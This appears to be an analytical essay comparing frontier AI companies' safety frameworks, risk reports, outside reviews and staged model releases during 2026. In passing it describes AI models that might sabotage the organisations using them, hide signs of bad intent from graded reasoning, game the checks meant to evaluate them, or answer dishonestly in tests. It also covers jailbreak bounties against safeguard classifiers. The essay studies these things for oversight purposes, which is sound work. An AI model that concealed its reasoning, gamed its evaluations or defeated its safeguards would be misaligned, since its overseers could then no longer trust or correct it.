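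OpenAI's own threshold for "severe harm" is much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's main framework sets no figure and refers to threats such as human extinction or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document. An attack that killed 500 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under California's definition but be too small to count under either company's main framework.

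A framework with a high bar for harm isn't necessarily lax, because safeguards against a weapon that could kill thousands should also prevent some smaller attacks. But those safeguards don't protect people from harm that comes from a different source, and the people harmed that way are often third parties.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A company also has to decide whether to judge a model by its absolute risk or its marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the risk the model poses, while marginal risk leaves out harm that other available models would cause anyway.

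Suppose five companies have equally capable models, any one of which would enable the same attack. The expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) is 100.

| Models withdrawn | Expected harm | Harm avoided |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| One | 100 | 0 |
| Four | 100 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 100 |

If five companies each release a model that an attacker could use, the five models together might create an expected harm of 100. But if one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses another. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its own marginal risk is zero while contributing to a total harm that none of them would choose.

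The first company to release such a model can't use this argument, because its marginal risk was 100 at the time. Neither can the last company still offering one after the other four withdraw. For the other companies, marginal risk depends on timing. If the harm builds up evenly over a year, a company that releases its model three months before anyone else adds 25.

Real models also differ, and if one is easier to trick, cheaper to use or better at the hardest step of an attack, withdrawing it would reduce the harm even if competitors kept theirs available. A company that relies on marginal risk should have to show that an attacker could do as well with another model, because the company has an interest in finding that its rivals' models are just as dangerous.

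Companies partly guard against this by measuring a model's abilities against a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests the best AI of 2023 for its threshold on new biological weapons. A model can't avoid these thresholds just because competitors have caught up. California's definition disregards publicly available information only if people can find it somewhere other than an AI model of this general kind. Companies usually consider rival models later, when they decide which safeguards they need.

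### Anthropic's change in February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policy focused on absolute risk. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If the company couldn't put the required protections in place, it would pause.

Version 3.0 removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that the risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others continued, it said, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

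The five-model example supports part of this argument, since withdrawing one model achieves nothing in that case. But Anthropic has often had one of the most capable models, and pausing the strongest model differs from withdrawing one of five equal ones. A pause by the leading company could also give competitors time to improve their safeguards, or persuade a government to act. Whether the careful company does more good by continuing to compete is a guess about politics as well as technology, and the company making that guess profits from continuing.

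The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons. Protecting model weights from theft by a hostile state is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also introduced Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. It calls the goals ambitious but does not treat them as hard commitments.

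GovAI's reaction was negative at first, mainly because it thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public criticism and possibly regulation, whereas a report that admits high risk but justifies the release would cause much less trouble. GovAI also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without adding Anthropic's new disclosures. It thought Anthropic could have promised minimum safety staffing or board approval for the most capable models, and noted that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

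GovAI then became more positive. It had never thought a pause likely, and the old policy already had an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The second widened this to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could be very expensive.

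GovAI preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't keep. It also valued the public goals, the new information about internal models and the fact that Anthropic hadn't lowered its existing protections. But it was still concerned that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

These are good reasons to publish a more honest policy, but they don't reduce the risk. If a company would never have paused, dropping its promise to pause means it no longer has to explain breaking that promise, but its behavior is otherwise the same.

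### What companies promise if competitors are less careful

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving models that reach its threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good as theirs.

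That leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the change. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't promise to. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

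These promises may soon matter. Anthropic's threshold includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress that the company observes or expects, if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had seen from current ones. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

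Outside reviewers can interpret the evidence differently from the developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's rule on competitors is more specific. If another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that danger. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and publish information to support its claim that they are stronger.

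Requiring a public announcement is useful because a company would probably rather not advertise weaker safeguards. Requiring OpenAI to stay more protective than the competitor is less reassuring. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on a hypothetical scale and a careless competitor's rate 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet that condition. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI judges that risk itself, and in the five-model example it would find no increase.

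Google DeepMind's rule is looser. Since version 3.0, its framework has allowed the company to consider marginal risk relative to competitors in release decisions (Zhu 2026, *Silent Revision*). The previous version had no such provision.

| Company | What a careless competitor changes | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It has no firm duty to delay in a close race | Board and Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
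| OpenAI | It may lower safeguards for that danger | No meaningful increase in overall risk, public notice, and safeguards stronger than the competitor's |
| Google DeepMind | Marginal risk may inform the release decision | None recorded by Zhu |

### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the process. The paper gives a score, supporting quotations and reasoning for each of the 780 company-criterion pairs.

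Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their rules, so low marks were likely. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median. The largest gap was in governance, where the best practices would have earned 75 per cent and the median was 20 per cent.

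Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they hadn't already listed. Companies often qualified important actions, such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider", and frequently left unclear who had the final decision. The researchers also warned that companies that measure risk against one another could all lower their standards together.

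The scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how good it is. A company could earn marks for a promise it later broke, while a careful company with a short document would do badly. The scoring also involves judgment, and it predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework.

### Changes that companies don't announce

Zhu compared successive versions of the frameworks with what the companies published about each revision, tracing 710 commitments across twelve revisions by seven companies. A change counted as material if it affected, for example, a commitment's scope, strength or consequences. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

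Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Readers of those accounts couldn't properly identify 64 per cent of the changes, including those the companies mentioned only vaguely, for example by naming a group of promises without explaining how they had changed. The companies left out 30 per cent of the changes altogether.

| Revision | Material changes | Omitted or only vaguely mentioned | Omitted altogether |
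|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them. In one, it removed a numerical limit on how often a model could give dishonest answers in a test and substituted a general description of acceptable risk.

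Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most revisions of its safety framework. It didn't publish one for the large revision in February 2026, but it did explain at length why it was dropping the commitment to pause. Zhu found that the framework's first major revision, in October 2024, had already replaced a promise to pause with a promise to reduce the interim risk promptly, and that Anthropic's account didn't identify this change.

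Seventy-five per cent of the changes to existing promises weakened, removed or relocated them. That figure excludes 173 new promises. With those included, weakened promises make up just under half of all material changes. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because both count minor and important promises equally.

Companies failed to properly identify 70 per cent of the promises they weakened, compared with 52 per cent of those they strengthened. They completely omitted 33 per cent of the weakened promises and 30 per cent of the strengthened ones. They were therefore vaguer about the promises they weakened, but hardly more likely to leave them out. Zhu doesn't infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people writing an account may concentrate on what they are proud of.

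A significant weakness of the study is that Claude models did the first round of classification and the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu classified the changes independently. The models also disagreed with Zhu fairly often about whether an announcement was clear or vague. Their results still pointed in the same direction as Zhu's, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

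Meta changed its response to a model at its "high" risk level from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and included this in its list of changes. Under the old version of its framework, Meta would withhold such a model and work to reduce the risk to moderate. The new version allows release if Meta has strong additional evidence that safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower and can withstand attack. The practical difference may be smaller than the headings suggest, but Meta's default is now to look for a way to make release acceptable rather than to refuse it.

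### From the text to the conduct

A framework is good evidence of what a company was willing to promise in public. Judging whether the company kept the promise requires other evidence, and sometimes even a detailed account isn't enough.

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical level for hacking until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it released Astra before finishing the rewrite it had promised in August.

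It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed the rule on halting. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and restarted a large training run on 28 August. Four days later it announced that Astra had reached Critical. OpenAI described the safeguards it had added, but not when it had settled on the standard they had to meet. If it settled on the standard before the work continued, it followed the rule. It could also argue that the rule didn't apply until it had reached its conclusion about Astra, but that reading would let a company keep training a dangerous model for as long as it took to reach a conclusion.

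Companies can also be more careful than their frameworks require. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release even though its policy had no hacking threshold, so outsiders would have had little reason to expect that decision from the policy alone.

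## System cards and risk reports: the reasons companies publish

When a company releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A hospital could use one to learn how often the model refuses to help with hacking. Anthropic has also promised to say publicly whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

Anthropic's policy requires it to explain in every Risk Report whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits", and if so why. The company aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", which would include the hospital.

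### The weighing in February 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the new policy. It has 45 pages on the danger of a model sabotaging the organisation using it, about four on benefits, and two sentences comparing risks and benefits. Anthropic rated the risk as low or very low in each of its four categories of catastrophe. It concluded that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because that work keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

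| Benefit named | Examples | Who gains most directly | Figures given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting AI to good use | Discounts for nonprofits, extra support for socially useful customers, tools for biologists | Some users | Discounts of 70–75%; over 10,000 scientists used some of the tools in 28 days |
| Making safety practices practical | Tests of model behaviour, defences against misuse, the safety policy itself | Other developers, and the public if they copy the practices | None |
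| Informing the world | Advice on export controls, research on jobs, system cards | Governments, researchers and readers | None |

Anthropic gives 13 examples of what it says it can do, or do better, because it builds some of the world's most capable models. Three reach users directly, and the other ten mostly work by influencing developers, governments and researchers. It argues that a company learns how to make a safeguard cheap only by using it while competing, and that other companies are more likely to copy a cheap safeguard. It also argues that officials have more reason to listen to a company that knows the technology first-hand.

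This argument has some merit, but it would support almost any release, because any release that brings in customers helps Anthropic stay at the frontier. Anthropic writes that it does not want to preserve its position "at all costs", but doesn't say which costs would be too high.

Neither of the two figures measures a gain. Ten thousand scientists might each have saved a month or ten minutes.

The comparison also leaves out a lot on both sides. It counts only catastrophic risks, so it excludes fraud and lost jobs. The benefits are limited to those Anthropic adds beyond what the rest of the industry provides, which excludes most of the everyday value people get from its Claude models. Without knowing which omission is larger, a reader can't tell whether the result favors the company.

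Anthropic counts the value of advising governments as a benefit of its position, but it calls its effect on other developers a "difficult-to-analyze caveat". It acknowledges that it may be speeding them up, because they can train on Claude's outputs without permission, learn from leaks, or attract money now that Anthropic has shown that AI sells. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states, so Anthropic isn't sure whether the effect is good or bad overall. Calling it a caveat is reasonable, but the value of advising governments is difficult to analyse too.

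The test also covers the company's activities as a whole, so it doesn't show whether any particular release was a good idea. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company releases five models. Four are each worth 30 to society, and the fifth does net harm of 60. The company passes with a total of 60, but it would have scored 120 without the fifth.

Anthropic did not specify what result would have made it stop. It would argue that precision is unnecessary while the risks are low, since even modest benefits can justify a very small risk. It expected the section on benefits to matter more if the risks rose. In February, this argument therefore depended almost entirely on whether the low risk ratings were right.

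In one case, Anthropic weighed harm to outsiders when making a decision. It had filters to stop people getting help with known biological weapons and considered extending the filters to new weapons. It hesitated because broader filters would also block useful medical and biological research, and it wasn't clear that the extra safety would be worth that loss to society. This passes one of the tests suggested earlier, because blocked researchers rarely make the news. But the argument was for fewer restrictions, which also suited the company commercially.

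### August 2026: more risk, same conclusion

In February, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible". In August, it rated the risk from misaligned models, which act in ways their developers would find unacceptable, as low. It gave the higher rating because it had become less certain. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* described this as a downgrade of the company's own safety verdict. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (the blogger mentioned above as thezvi), says the conclusion on costs and benefits did not change.

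The two conclusions are consistent, because a low risk can still be worth taking. But they don't help a reader work out how high the risk would have to be for Anthropic to change its answer.

Mowshowitz lists eleven kinds of benefit from the August report. They include restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, keeping to limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, supporting state safety laws, publishing information about risks, working on especially beneficial uses of AI, and being successful while acting responsibly. He saw some merit in several of these claims, but less than he had hoped for from Anthropic, and he thought the company obviously couldn't be objective about the result.

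Several of the benefits are restraints on Anthropic's own products. A chemical plant that fits a filter pollutes less, but its neighbours are no better off than they would be without the plant. The restraint becomes a benefit if other companies copy it, or if a less careful company would have taken Anthropic's place. Anthropic may believe that both conditions hold, but each is hard to show.

The August report puts numbers on one danger, new biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given group tries to make such a weapon, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. With ten such groups, multiplying the three gives a chance of catastrophe between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, the range Mowshowitz reports. He thought some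 of the inputs were much too low, partly because Anthropic itself cites evidence that secret weapons programmes already exist.

Anthropic also estimated that a 1 per cent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If the figure is $200 billion, the event would cost $20 trillion. At the top of Anthropic's range, about 0.2 per cent a year, the expected damage is $40 billion a year. If releasing a model raised that chance by a tenth (an invented figure), it would add $4 billion a year in expected damage, or $40 billion if the weapon did ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which Anthropic thinks possible.

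People could dispute every number in that sum. But they could also compare it with an estimate of the model's value to patients, scientists and everyone else, and see which assumptions would reverse the conclusion. Anthropic had some of the information needed to estimate the costs, but no comparable figure for the benefits.

### A different test at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's published reasons for releasing Astra were different. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a model's usefulness doesn't count toward meeting that requirement. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also depended on an argument that a model was safe.

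A test of this kind gives third parties some protection that a cost-benefit test doesn't. Under a pure cost-benefit test, a large gain to users can outweigh a serious harm to a few third parties. If a company has to make the risk small whatever the benefits, it can't use gains to users to justify a larger risk.

But the test can also depend on an unstated judgment about benefits. Nobody can decide how much risk is "sufficiently" small without some idea of what people get in return, and most would accept more risk from a cure for cancer than from a better video filter. The test also gives a company no reason to count what people lose when it is too cautious. When Astra's safeguards block people defending computer systems, both they and the people they protect are worse off, but reducing that harm wouldn't help a model pass.

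Anthropic therefore explains its reasons more fully than a safeguards test requires. But a short weighing without numbers can support whatever the company already wanted to do, whereas outsiders can at least try to reproduce the results of a safeguards test.

### What outside reviewers found

One of the low ratings in February concerned AI that automates research and so speeds up dangerous technologies, including AI itself. METR found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The company's newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached the top of most relevant tests, so they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic relied instead on staff judgments about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. It argued that if the model couldn't easily do so, it posed very little risk of automating research.

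Staff who use a model every day are well placed to judge it, but 16 is a small number, and they work for the company whose risk they are rating. The inference is also weak, because AI can greatly speed up a research team without being able to replace anyone on it.

The review had some effect. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version in May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match the update. But by then customers had been using Opus 4.6 for months. METR was more favourable about Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by the same model. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clearly represented, though further analysis could have improved it in places.

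METR's later checks differed in how much METR could see and how much control Anthropic had over what METR published. In September, METR contributed a summary to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered one part of the August report. In November, METR published a review of the section on automated research and a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

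| METR's work | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests of METR's own | Could edit METR's draft; METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Acceleration study, November | Extensive internal data and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

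Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not alter their conclusions. That counts in Anthropic's favour, but a reviewer who knows the company can veto publication may write more cautiously from the start.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the November study took a small team 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. It may not apply to messier work without clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

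The study made one sentence in the August report look incomplete. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

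The public version left out the uncertainty in Anthropic's estimate, although Anthropic can defend the sentence as its best guess. The uncertainty mattered most near two, the figure at which the company's own policy called for stronger safeguards, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was.

### The threshold Anthropic said it had met

Anthropic would reach its threshold for automated AI research if progress doubled as described above and the doubling also seemed likely to lead to further acceleration. It would also reach the threshold if it had models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

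Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally make AI training nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would make it 81 times more effective. Making every researcher twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve that, because progress also depends on things like the supply of chips.

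In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the November study, read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published the study, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress. METR's work may have influenced this statement, but Anthropic had the underlying data and had warned investors before the study came out.

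Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the following:

- carry out ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats from staff or models
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, including by examining the model's internal workings
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
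- publish the results in its Risk Reports, with review by at least one disinterested outside expert

None of these obliges Anthropic to stop developing or releasing models. It has a duty to delay only when it has a clear lead or when every competitor at the threshold can make a strong safety case.

Anthropic recommends more for the whole industry. It says a developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither attackers backed by leading states nor insiders, including its chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard unilaterally. Mowshowitz notes that in August Anthropic's protection of model weights still didn't cover attacks by nation states.

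The timing of outside review is also unclear when Anthropic treats the threshold as met only because it expects future models to cross it. The policy requires a full review when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If no current model has, Anthropic could argue that the duty hasn't begun. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in that case, but it had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it.

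### What the admissions cost

Companies can fairly reply that these documents would contain far fewer embarrassing admissions if they were mainly public relations. In August, Anthropic disclosed that for about eleven months it had handled exchanges with contractors, about 133 million in total, without its biological weapons filters. According to Mowshowitz, roughly 50,000 people were involved, and the lapse came from a setting that marked their traffic as internal. The disclosure became a headline a few months before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

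Anthropic also reported a repeated mistake in training. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning to grading in 5.1 per cent of the relevant training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. It had believed it had fixed almost all such errors, but then found more.

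Critics, regulators and competitors can use disclosures like these. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of Risk Reports, was grateful for this one because Anthropic did not have to reveal most of what it contains. If readers punish a company for admitting mistakes that its rivals keep quiet about, companies will admit fewer mistakes.

The admissions are more believable because they hurt Anthropic, but some hurt it less than others. Admitting that a filter failed is simply embarrassing. Announcing that AI is doubling the pace of research warns the public, but it is also good news for an investor who wants Anthropic to stay ahead. Anthropic also described the failures as a representative sample, so outsiders have to trust it about the ones it left out.

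### Reasons written by the decider

The redactions to METR's November study show how hard it is to separate public and private reasons. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI development is dangerous, withholding such information protects everyone, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. METR could state its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but readers still can't check much of the reasoning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue, and suggests that Congress ask for the full version.

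Outside review has also concentrated on risks rather than benefits. METR's reviews of the two Risk Reports cover misalignment and automated research, and its November study covers the pace of progress. None of them reviews the benefits section, where the company's interest is hardest to distinguish from the world's. The policy lets reviewers dispute any key claim in a Risk Report, so a reviewer could challenge the cost-benefit conclusion, but doing so would take skills closer to an economist's than to a model tester's.

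Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes another review, written by Claude, of its misalignment assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised the concern that training may teach models to do well on the measures Anthropic uses to check them. That concern may be valid, but a review by the company's own model cannot replace an independent one.

Anthropic publishes its weighing of risks and benefits every few months, usually after the models it covers are already in use. By then, the company has a strong incentive to conclude that it chose well, and readers can't tell the reasons that led to a release from reasons someone thought of later. The policy does require later reports to review whether some decisions about internal use still seem reasonable, which could expose a bad one. Readers would learn more if Anthropic recorded, before a release, what level of risk or lack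 of benefit would make it hold the model back, and later published that record alongside what it did.

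## Models held back or released in stages

A company that holds back a finished model usually gives up money, so what it does is better evidence of its priorities than the reasons it gives afterwards. OpenAI had little money to give up in the best-known early case, GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt for several plausible paragraphs. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of the four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam.

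OpenAI published the second version in May, the third in August and the largest in November. Between releases it watched for misuse, while outside researchers tested how credible readers found the text and how well software could detect it. By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and two young researchers had already trained and published their own copy. Some scientists had accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The outcome doesn't show whether they were right, because it would have been much the same if the danger had been small or if the delay had given people time to prepare. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2019, so it had less to lose by waiting than the leading companies did by 2026.

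### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company first spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour, a step it had never taken before internal use, because it worried that the model might damage internal systems. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help.

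Outsiders learned of the model on 26 March, when a misconfigured website exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files, including draft posts about the model, according to the Roborhythms blog post *Anthropic Built an AI They're Afraid to Ship. That Should Concern You*, which credits Fortune with breaking the story. Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April and said it would not make it generally available.

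Instead, Anthropic gave access to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself; the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software; the bank JPMorganChase; and nine technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

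Participants paid $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). Anthropic promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in usage credits. If about 50 organisations shared the credits equally, each would get up to $2 million, enough for 16 billion tokens of output. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since Anthropic sets the price.

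Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to restrict the model's release. The company wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had judged the catastrophic risks covered by the policy to be low, and it thought the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even after a general release. The policy has no threshold for hacking, so Anthropic could have sold the model to everyone in April without violating it.

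Anthropic's restraint is more impressive because it was voluntary, but that also put the decision outside the process described in its policy. The system card attributes the decision to keep Mythos Preview off the market to "we". It names the Responsible Scaling Officer as the person who decides how a new model changes the company's risk assessment, but that is a separate decision. A voluntary restriction also has no rule for when it should end.

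### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was at first available only to existing Glasswing participants.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Price per million tokens, in / out |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 24 February | Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff | – |
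| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | $25 / $125 |
| By early June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | $25 / $125 |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Everyone | $10 / $50 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing participants | $10 / $50 |
| By November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | $8 / $40 |

The underlying model was still at least as dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 was modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The difference was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request to Fable 5. If a request concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, or looks like an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told.

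Anthropic tested these classifiers with a public bounty programme. Participants spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on many requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch attackers before they do much damage. It also began keeping all customers' traffic on these models for 30 days so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests.

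Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". More than 95 per cent of sessions never switched to the older model, Opus. But most requests about biology and chemistry did, so the safeguards can severely restrict a small group of users while leaving most sessions unaffected. Suppose one session in 50 came from a biologist and Opus answered in all of them. Only 2 per cent of sessions would be affected, but the biologists would hardly get to use Fable 5 for their work. Anthropic planned to let a small number of life scientists use a version without the biology filters.

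Fable 5 also hands over requests that would help people build frontier AI models, and this filter is harder to interpret. Anthropic says in the system card that it doesn't want to speed up developers who may lack comparable safeguards, which is a genuine concern about third parties. But the filter also stops competitors from using Anthropic's best model to compete with it, and a heading in the system card calls an early version of the filter "competitive use safeguards".

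The sequence comes fairly close to a staged release. In April, Anthropic set no date for general access. It wrote that what it learned from Mythos Preview would inform later releases and their safeguards, and it waited until it thought the safeguards were strong enough. But it had not published a standard for "strong enough", so in June nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards had met the standard or Anthropic had lowered it. The US government later forced a temporary suspension of both models, so Anthropic was not the only party able to decide whether they were available.

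### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic says it restricted Mythos Preview to protect people from attacks, and its actions fit that explanation. It chose partners who could fix widely used software, and it lifted the restriction on harmless uses once it could separate them from dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that, after the headlines had passed, the company was still restricting the unfiltered model in its newest version, although by then security teams could apply for access through a regular verification programme.

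A shortage of computing power doesn't fully explain Anthropic's restrictions. A company with a shortage can raise prices or use a waiting list, so it doesn't need to forbid its partners to use the model for ordinary programming. A shortage also can't explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, since the two have the same weights and the same price. Anthropic may still have been short of computing power. The high price in April fits this, as does its decision in June to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to buy credits until the company had enough capacity.

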